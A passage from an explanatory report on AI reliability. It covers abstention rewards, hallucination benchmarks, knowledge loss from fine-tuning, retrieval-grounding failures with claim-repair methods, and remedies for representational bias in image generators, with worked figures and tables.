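At the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell by 22.2 percentage points and its right answers by 19.5, so it lost almost one right answer for each error it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer, Qwen's average score per question would rise from −0.63 to 0.07. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, it would fall from 0.68 to 0.48, which illustrates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Some of the drop in right answers may come from the training rather than from abstention, because Qwen also got fewer questions right after the run in which it never abstained.

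Granite stopped answering altogether at the same reward. It had been right less than half the time, so answering everything would have earned slightly less than zero, while abstaining on everything earned 0.3. Unless Granite could tell which questions it would get right, abstaining on everything was its best policy under these rewards. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward chosen for one model will suit another.

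Training with the rewards did not teach Granite to abstain on open-ended maths problems. It had abstained on only 0.03% of them before training, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Its wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems. Jha and colleagues also trained a version that they first fine-tuned on medical questions, with 30% of the correct answers replaced at random by "I don't know", before applying the rewards. This version abstained on 39% of the maths problems and got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right. The version trained on rewards alone got 66% right. The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

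### How often leading models guess

By autumn 2026, the best-known models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of difficult facts in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% at high effort. In September, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for the model before it, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

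Astra's 51% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than any other model, with 79% right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the published description implies, about 12% of Fable's responses were wrong and about 9% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate would then be about 12/21, or 57%, so it appears to guess on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly.

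The rate can rise when a model improves, because it leaves out the questions that the model gets right. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 500 right and 200 wrong and abstaining on 300. Its rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 200 of the questions on which it abstained. It now gets 700 right and 200 wrong and abstains on 100, so its rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%, although it makes no more errors than before.

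A low rate does not show that a model knows much either. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion weights, had a rate of 8%. A model that small can store far fewer facts than Fable, so it almost certainly got this rate by abstaining often. The rate also does not measure how many of those abstentions were unnecessary. Abstaining 100% of the time, as Granite did, would give a perfect rate of zero.

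Net scores avoid some of these problems because they also count right answers. But under the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, subtracting one point for each wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 50%. A company that wanted its assistant to be 80% sure before answering would subtract four points for each wrong answer, which would lower Fable's score from 67 to about 31.

Developers' own figures can be far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within about three hours. The 2% figure and the 51% from Artificial Analysis can both be accurate if they are based on different questions and denominators, so neither predicts how often an applicant would receive a false answer.

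### What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks, such as a company's own, can make it less accurate on facts it previously got right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

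The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did little harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A version fine-tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about the best-known facts correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

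Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a simple equation:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

Suppose half of the facts in the training set are already known to the model and half are unknown. If the model learns to answer only the known half, its predicted accuracy is about 40.6%. If training continues until it has also learned the unknown half, this falls to about 36.4%. Removing the unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the damage, but that doesn't help a company that wants to teach the model those facts.

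### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for ways to add facts without this loss. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. Its accuracy peaked at 93% while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when they left out the unknown facts, so the new facts caused the loss, not fine-tuning itself.

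| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | About 91% |
| Standard fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation uses an earlier copy of the model as its teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued with known and unknown facts together, using

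loss = task loss + λ × distance from the teacher.

The task loss falls as the model gives the right answers more probability. The distance measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the teacher's, and λ, here 1, is the weight on that distance. Suppose the teacher gives "France" a probability of 0.9 and all other answers a combined 0.1. Ignoring a setting that sharpens the probabilities, the distance is about 0.01 if the new model gives "France" 0.85, but about 0.23 if it gives it 0.6. Training can therefore make small changes with little penalty, but a large change must reduce the task loss enough to offset the added distance. The model's score on other known facts fell by only about 2 points.

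Training only a model's attention layers suits a company that wants to change how the model responds but not what it knows. Attention layers pass information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts, but learned almost none of the new ones. This method could teach the recruitment assistant a polite style, but not the company's visa policy.

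Self-distillation and attention-only training also helped preserve known facts in a more realistic test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Standard fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. Attention-only training improved the quality of responses less than standard fine-tuning did, while self-distillation improved it slightly more. Accuracy fell less than in the main experiment, and even with standard fine-tuning it ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion weights or fewer, so the size of the effect in the largest commercial models remains uncertain.

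### Why new facts disturb old ones

A model might lose old facts because it runs out of capacity, because training teaches it to answer whether or not it has a basis, or because similar facts interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million random codes reduced it by no more than 4. Neither a lack of capacity nor a general habit of answering would explain such a large difference.

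The interference account treats the model's memory as a set of associations between an internal representation of each subject and an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score for "Greece" whenever a similar representation appears. Milan's is similar, so its score for "Greece" rises too. If enough new facts do this, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". To a first approximation, the change in an old fact's scores is

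learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two subjects.

In another test with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced varying amounts of the names with random code. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points for fully name-like places, by 7.2 and 3.8 points for two groups with progressively less name-like names, and by 2.1 points for pure codes. Before fine-tuning, the model's representations of the more name-like places were also more similar to its representations of real cities.

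The account predicts that order better than it predicts the amount of damage. It estimates total interference by multiplying the number of new facts by their average squared overlap with an old one. The measured similarity was 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for name-like places. If those figures represent overlap, a million codes should interfere about 40 times as much as 10,000 name-like places, but they did less damage. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative. They also say that some of the old facts may still be in the model but be harder to recall, in which case reasoning before answering might recover them.

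In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with birth years, death years, university subjects and universities, and taught a model some of these facts before fine-tuning it. When all the fine-tuning examples of one kind, such as university subjects, were new to the model, its accuracy on facts of that kind it had already learned fell by more than half. The model also attended less to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words of the question. Errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even if their meaning was different.

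Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored attention to the names and reduced the errors. The timing of those facts matters, and the number of training passes probably does too, because known facts made up half of the training set in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment and did not prevent the 15-point loss. A company handbook is close to the worst case that Dang and colleagues describe, since whole categories of its facts, such as leave allowances and visa rules, may be new to the model. A company that fine-tunes on one should test the model before and afterwards on facts outside the handbook, because a test on the handbook alone would not detect errors that the training causes on other facts.

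## Retrieval grounding and what it leaves unsolved

A company can avoid this damage by giving the model the relevant handbook passage when someone asks a question, rather than training the model on the handbook. When a policy changes, the company replaces a document instead of retraining the model. Retrieval grounding can greatly reduce false answers if the documents contain what the user wants to know. But the model may still misreport the documents, or answer when they contain nothing relevant.

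### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the company's documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When an applicant asks whether the company sponsors visas, the system makes an embedding of her question and searches for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

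similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the passage's. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

Two-number embeddings are enough to show how a search can fail, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Suppose the question is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on the right to work is (1, 0), and a passage on Visa payment cards for travelling staff is (0.8, 0.6). The right-to-work passage scores 0.6 and the payment-card passage 0.96, so the system fetches the wrong one.

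Many systems then rank the candidates again with a slower model that reads each passage together with the question. The highest-ranked few go into the prompt. The language model writes an answer from them, usually with citations, but each step in this process can introduce an error.

| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A rule loses its exception | "We sponsor visas" ends one passage and "for drivers only" begins the next |
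| Search | The right passage is missing | The question brings up the rules for payment cards |
| Ranking | A worse passage comes first | The 2023 visa policy outranks the 2026 one |
| Insertion | Too much text hides the relevant part | The visa rule sits in the middle of forty pages |
| Answer | The model misreads the passage or adds to it | The assistant extends the drivers' rule to warehouse staff |
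| Citation | The source does not support the claim | The assistant cites the leave policy for a visa rule |

Later steps can rarely correct a failed search. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the system searches once, before the model starts writing, so the model can't search again for a missing passage. The system also searches even when the question doesn't require it, which can make some answers worse.

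Newer "agentic" systems let the model control the search. At each step it can search, reason about what it has found, use another tool or stop. It keeps the results in a working memory that guides the next step. Suppose an applicant asks whether she could later move to the Rotterdam depot on the same visa. The model might first find out which country the depot is in, then search for that country's visa rules. Mishra and colleagues warn that an early mistake can compound over later steps.

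Fetching more passages doesn't reliably solve the problem, because models often overlook relevant text in the middle of a long prompt. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) measured the effect of length using documents, such as leases, generated from invented facts, so every question had a known answer that no model could have memorised. The best models answered more than 80% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, but accuracy fell significantly with longer ones. Questions that required combining several documents, such as the total rent across a landlord's leases, were much harder than questions about one. The generated documents are tidier than most real archives. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells software to businesses.

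### Truth and support

An answer can be false even when a document supports it, like the 25 days of leave that the assistant quoted from an outdated handbook. The assistant might also tell an applicant something true that none of the company's documents supports, such as that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands.

The two problems have different remedies. Someone has to correct the handbook, because a model that follows it more faithfully will repeat the error more reliably. The Rotterdam answer came from the model's memory, which is adequate for geography but useless for a policy the model has never seen. A company that allows answers from memory on harmless subjects should therefore check that the model does not also answer questions about the company's own rules from memory.

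Tests of whether a source supports an answer usually don't check whether the source is accurate. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as a lack of support and treats outdated information and failed searches as separate problems. A system could therefore score well on this measure and still give applicants last year's rules.

### What web search achieved on hard questions

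In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model continued each conversation with two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims.

For the first three subjects, an automatic judge took up to five claims from each answer, found the cited sources and read their full text, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. For example, one model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as evidence that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that stay the same over time. Checking only that the paper exists would have missed this error. In programming, the judge counted the whole answer as a hallucination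 if it used a package or function that does not exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

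Search roughly halved Opus's average rate and cut GPT's by more than a quarter. It was better at preventing false references than at making models report their sources accurately. On research questions, Opus's false references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

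Part of the reason is that a paper's title appears on many web pages, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. The models often could not open the PDFs their searches found. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains some of the difference. Opus's lower rate may therefore partly reflect easier-to-read sources rather than more careful reading.

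The two increases, for GPT on legal cases and Opus on programming, are small enough to be due to chance. But search showed no benefit in either case, where a user might expect one. Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort affected its legal answers more than search did, with a rate of 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

These rates would be too pessimistic for simple questions, because HalluHard concentrates on obscure material and asks for detailed answers. GPT-5-thinking with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The rates also depend on an imperfect judge, which agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. This check covered only ten answers about research.

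Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are also several releases old. Without search or extended reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, so the newest models probably do better. That trend doesn't show how much search still helps them, or whether they still misreport the sources they find.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval products on a large scale, because an invented precedent can ruin a case. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source, even a real one, that did not support it.

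The tests date from 2024, and the products have since changed. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from the Stanford study, but put them to general-purpose models rather than legal products. Their rates with search, 33.0% and 35.6%, are similar to the older ones but count individual claims instead of whole answers. These results can't show whether the legal tools have improved, though they suggest that web access had not made legal questions easy for general-purpose models by early 2026.

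### Questions that the documents cannot answer

Finding a fact and admitting that it is absent are separate abilities. Roig found that models good at finding facts in documents could still invent facts that the documents did not contain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested both abilities in three commercial retrieval products in August 2026. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires all work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

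The researchers asked each product 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. They found one web page for each question and gave every product the same 1,000 pages. They later discovered that 18 of the pages did not contain the answer, but kept them and used those questions to test whether the products would decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without any documents, served as the comparison.

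| System | Correct answers | Correct when it answered | Declined | Answered when the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google's product | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 34.0% | 16.0% | – |

Retrieval greatly improved accuracy, but under favourable conditions. The collection contained an answer to 982 of the 1,000 questions, whereas applicants to a real company will ask about many things that its handbook omits. The questions also had short answers and covered public subjects, so a model could sometimes supply a missing answer from memory.

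Google's product answered in 53 of 54 trials with the 18 unanswerable questions. Of those answers, 33 were correct but unsupported, and a test that checked only correctness would count them as successes. The other 20 (38%) were wrong, compared with 3% of the product's answers across the whole test. The model has nothing to remember about private documents, so do Rosario and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with them, but they did not test any.

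The difference between Google's product and the other two is too large to be due to chance, even with only 18 questions. OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products differ by about one question, which is too little to show which is better. CustomGPT.ai has an interest in the result, which is a reason for caution, though the team released its logs and its own product did not come first. OpenAI's product led on a score that subtracted four points for each wrong or unsupported answer.

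Instructions don't seem to explain Google's result. The team instructed the OpenAI and Google products to answer from the documents and gave them wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept instructions with each question, so its product never received these, but it declined most often. When it declined a question that the documents could answer, its search had returned no sources in 89% of cases. It seems to decline when its search finds nothing, while Google's product answers regardless of what its search returns.

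A system that declines to answer when its search finds nothing will still give most of its wrong answers. On questions that the documents could answer, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Google's wrong answers came with retrieved passages. An applicant who trusts an answer because it has a link would get almost no warning that it was wrong. In pilot tests, a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures occurred even though the right answer was in the retrieved text, so better search alone would not have prevented them.

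### Checking claims against their sources

One check that takes little computation uses the model's own probabilities. If a passage states that the company sponsors visas for drivers, the model should assign a high probability to "drivers" and a low one to "warehouse staff". *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) tested this with four models of up to 14 billion weights, comparing supported answers with answers of similar length that contained an unsupported detail. The unsupported answer had the higher perplexity, meaning the model found it less predictable, in 81% to 91% of comparisons across eight combinations of model and dataset. Random guessing would give 50%.

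Perplexity failed as a signal when the search supplied too little evidence. When the model received only the top passage, the figure dropped to 29% for one combination and 20% for another, so unsupported answers usually looked more certain than supported ones. The model was answering fluently from what it had learned in training. A second passage raised both figures to about 75%. Each of these tests used only 100 answers. On a separate set of answers that people had checked by hand, the average was 58%, so low perplexity is weak evidence that an ordinary answer is safe.

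A more direct check splits an answer into separate factual claims and compares each with the source. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a language model the source and one claim at a time and took its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as a measure of support:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" 0.48, the claim scores 0.2. The system deleted any claim that scored below 0.5, replaced it with a sentence from the source or had another model rewrite it. Before accepting a replacement or rewrite, the system looked for new names, dates and numbers and checked the text against the source again. If a rewrite failed, the system tried a replacement, and if a replacement failed, it deleted the claim.

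One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while the rewrite kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement can fail badly by changing the subject. In a description of a restaurant, the system replaced a claim about the classy atmosphere with a complaint from the source about the menu.

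The team tried these repairs on 916 answers that a separate detector had flagged, then used three language models to check whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty, according to Qwen | According to Llama | According to Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
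| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked deletion first and rewriting last, but they disagreed widely about the size of the improvement. They were also far stricter than the human annotators. Of the 176 flagged answers that the annotators had found clean, Qwen accepted 25.6%, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the estimated size of the improvement. Deletion also has a built-in advantage on this measure, since an empty answer contains nothing unsupported, and nobody asked readers which version they found most useful.

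The claim checker caught 86% of the claims that people had marked as unsupported, but people had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that reached it. The detector had left another 1,581 clean answers alone, so the edits affected about 8% of all clean answers.

When a checker wrongly deletes a correct claim, it can change the meaning of what remains. Suppose a recruitment assistant correctly writes, "We sponsor visas. This applies only to drivers." If the checker removes the second sentence, a warehouse applicant will read an offer of sponsorship that doesn't apply to them. A company that deletes claims automatically should check whether the remaining answer still means the same thing, and send doubtful cases to a recruiter.

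Readers should interpret automatic scores for whole models with similar care. Since 2023, Vectara has run a public leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise articles. The rate covers only the articles a model summarised, so a model could lower it by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore publishes each model's answer rate as well. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the limits of existing detectors and proposes a replacement, FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-labelled examples of hallucinations. These examples substantially improved the model's judgements.

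### When grounding suits the harm

Retrieval is a good remedy for false answers when the correct answer is in a document that somebody keeps up to date and the search can find. It is well suited to questions about obscure facts. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about obscure real ones. The models had probably seen enough about the real ones in training to attempt an answer, but not enough to get it right. A search can supply the missing details.

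Retrieval grounding suits other questions less well. If an applicant asks when she will hear back and no recruiter has decided, the assistant should decline to guess and pass the question on. If a manager asks how many applicants need sponsorship, a database query is safer than having a model count them from hundreds of application forms.

Retrieval does little to reduce the other three harms, which rarely come from a missing fact. An image generator can retrieve staff records showing that a third of the company's managers are women and still not produce that share across forty separate pictures. Retrieved text can also introduce unsafe or biased material.

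The company can test before launch whether its assistant declines to answer questions that its documents don't cover. It can temporarily remove the visa policy from the collection and ask about visas in several different ways. If the assistant still answers, adding documents will not fix the fault, because the assistant will do the same with the next question the documents don't cover.

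## Representational bias in text and images

To correct the skewed pictures of warehouse managers, someone first has to decide what share should show women. A third, the share of women among the company's own managers, is only one possible target.

### Four kinds of skewed portrayal

A group is under-represented when it appears less often than some baseline would suggest. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a generator that worsened an existing skew in its training data. Women appeared in about 10% of its pictures of engineers, compared with 25% in the training data.

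Stereotyping links a group to a role, trait or setting that the user did not ask for, as when the prompt "boy feeding woman" produces a picture of a woman feeding a boy. A demeaning association links a group to something shameful. For example, the prompt "a person stealing" can produce images of people with dark skin. Erasure means leaving a group out or refusing to show it. One system responded to the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a notice that the request might break its content policy.

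One picture of a male judge does not show that an image generator is skewed toward men. Suppose a third of judges are women and the generator picks each judge's sex at random in that proportion. On average, two pictures in three will show a man, and about one set of ten in every ten will include at least nine men. A set of a hundred will include 98 or more men only about once in 300 trillion sets, so that result would be strong evidence of a skew. A single output can sometimes be clearly demeaning, such as a racist caricature, but one picture of a dark-skinned thief could be chance. A refusal is evidence of erasure only if the system accepts similar requests about other people.

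### Which share is right?

If the logistics company orders forty pictures of warehouse managers, twenty would have to show women to achieve parity between men and women, and about thirteen to match the company's own managers. Researchers and companies have defended at least four targets.

Parity, meaning equal shares for every group, is easy to measure and does not reproduce past exclusion in new images. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) aim for parity because they consider choosing a different share for each profession subjective. But the result depends on which groups they count, and four racial groups at 25% each would match few real workplaces. Equal numbers can also hide a stereotype, for example if all the women are taking notes while the men give orders.

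Other researchers compare pictures with the real makeup of a profession, usually using US labour statistics. In one audit that Smith and colleagues cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the workforce figures. This target is accurate, but it reproduces the historical bias that Suresh and Guttag describe, which matters because pictures can change what viewers believe about the groups in a profession. For some prompts, the statistics are a poor guide. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) decline to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because those records partly reflect how the police work.

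The general population is a natural baseline for prompts that mention no profession, such as "someone walking a dog". Google has argued similarly that its users come from all over the world and may want to see a range of people. But the populations of Norway, Kenya and the world are very different, and none of them is a good guide to a historical scene.

Nizam and Davis propose letting the user choose the target. This makes the decision visible and open to challenge, but a user could choose a target that excludes a group. Most users probably won't choose a target, so the developer still has to set a default.

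Smith and colleagues found that most studies barely justify their targets. Many also don't specify how close to the target is close enough, which lets researchers present any improvement as fairness achieved. Some tolerance is necessary because results vary by chance. A generator that picks men and women with equal probability will produce fewer than 18 or more than 22 women in a set of forty pictures about 43% of the time.

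### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest remedy adds a detail that the user left out, such as gender. For example, if the user asks for "a warehouse manager", the system sends the generator twenty requests for a female manager and twenty for a male one. This works without access to the generator's weights but, like an output filter, leaves the model unchanged.

Nizam and Davis built their proposal on this method. The user picks equal shares, statistics for a country or the world, or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up any statistics needed, cites its sources, estimates its confidence and writes a separate prompt for each group. If it finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of six skin tones, unless the user has chosen another default.

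They measured the distance between the target and the pictures as

error = Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the share of pictures with skin tone i and qᵢ is the target share. Suppose 70% of the people have light skin, 25% medium and 5% dark, and the target is a third each. The error is 0.37² + 0.08² + 0.28², or about 0.22. A perfect match would score zero.

The next table shows the average error for pictures of 30 occupations from one version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

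| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
| Nizam and Davis, equal shares | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

EntiGen and ITI-GEN, two earlier remedies, made the balance worse by overcorrecting. With EntiGen, 92.9% of the people depicted in low-status jobs had dark skin. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions in training data mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a request for dark skin has a strong effect and a request for light skin has little. Their method avoids most of the problem by giving each group a fixed number of pictures.

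The error was low, but Nizam and Davis did not test whether adding "Black" or "Asian" to a prompt also changed clothing, expression or setting, which could introduce a new stereotype while correcting the numbers. They wrote many prompts in terms of race but measured skin tone, so the test can't establish whether the racial shares matched a target. When they set lopsided targets, the skin tones shifted as intended.

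### Steering and fine-tuning

Other methods change the generator's internal representation of the prompt. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) starts from prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and finds the directions in their embeddings that separate the groups. It then removes much of the group information from a new prompt's embedding while trying to keep the rest of its meaning. It also adds some random variation along the same directions, because otherwise the people in the images can look artificially neutral.

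They tested it on 100 professions. Their balance score is 1 if every group appears equally often and 0 if only one appears, so a set with 90% men scores 0.2.

| Method | Gender balance | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.167 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding an instruction such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| Separate prompts for men and women | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.586 |
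| FairImagen | 0.560 | 0.771 | 0.541 |

FairImagen more than tripled the gender balance score but reduced image quality by about 6%. Separate prompts did better on both balance and quality, but people had to write them for each case. Race was harder to balance than gender. The race balance score rose from 0.193 to 0.389 with FairImagen and to 0.444 with separate prompts.

Separate prompts did worse than FairImagen on historical subjects. They produced some women for subjects such as "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith", whereas FairImagen still produced mostly men. The test was small, and the blacksmith is a less clear case than the Pope because some medieval smiths were women. But it shows how a remedy that works for "a CEO" can fail when the prompt already implies who should appear.

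Sambandham and Schön add a direction instead of removing one. They subtract the embedding of "a doctor" from that of "a female doctor", repeat this for nine other professions and average the differences. Adding this average to the embedding of "a carpenter" makes the generator more likely to show a woman. The system can vary gender and race from picture to picture by choosing among such directions at random.

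The table averages their results for firefighters, mechanics, flight attendants and nurses. They treat all four as new to the method, but mechanics are also among the ten professions they list for calculating the directions, so the result for mechanics is a weaker test. Diversity runs from 0, if everyone belongs to one group, to 1, if the groups are equally represented. Recognisability is three other models' confidence that the picture showed the right profession.

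| Method, on the FLUX.1-dev generator | Gender diversity | Racial diversity | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| DebiasVL | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Embedding Arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Averages hide some failures, such as Concept Algebra reducing gender diversity among flight attendants from 0.41 to 0.24. Embedding Arithmetic kept the professions recognisable at the strength used here, but not at more than about twice that strength. It also shifts the whole picture in one direction, so a prompt for "a team of doctors" might produce identical-looking people. The test counted only two genders and four races, partly because the classifier often mistook Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces for Indian ones.

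Fine-tuning an image generator often means training a small set of additional weights to bring the mix of people in its images closer to a target. Developers can also change how much each group counts in the image data. These methods act closer to the cause of the bias than prompt rewriting does, but they require more computation and access to the model. Smith and colleagues found no standard test that compares the remedies on bias, image quality, match to the prompt and side effects together. Developers therefore can't reliably choose between fine-tuning and steering from the published figures.

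### Pictures of disabled people

Most of these tests count genders, races or skin tones, which reveals little about how a picture portrays someone. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion XL with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, whose developers did much more to prevent skewed portrayals.

Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 both tended to depict "a person with a disability" as someone with a mobility impairment. In Stable Diffusion XL, these pictures had an average similarity of 0.90 to pictures of mobility impairment, compared with 0.81 for blindness and 0.82 for deafness. The corresponding figures for DALL·E 3 were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.79, so its tendency was somewhat weaker.

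The results for mood were less favourable to DALL·E 3. Tian and colleagues generated pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. An automatic test rated the overall mood as negative in 99.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's, but human raters shown a picture from each model chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. DALL·E 3's scenes contained more detail, which can add emotional depth but also gives the model more opportunities to add stereotypes.

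This is weak evidence that mitigation creates stereotypes. The study had only three raters, their agreement was modest, and only one showed a statistically significant preference. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the extra detail may be unrelated to OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias. The results do show that an automatic score can improve while people find the pictures worse.

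### The Gemini images

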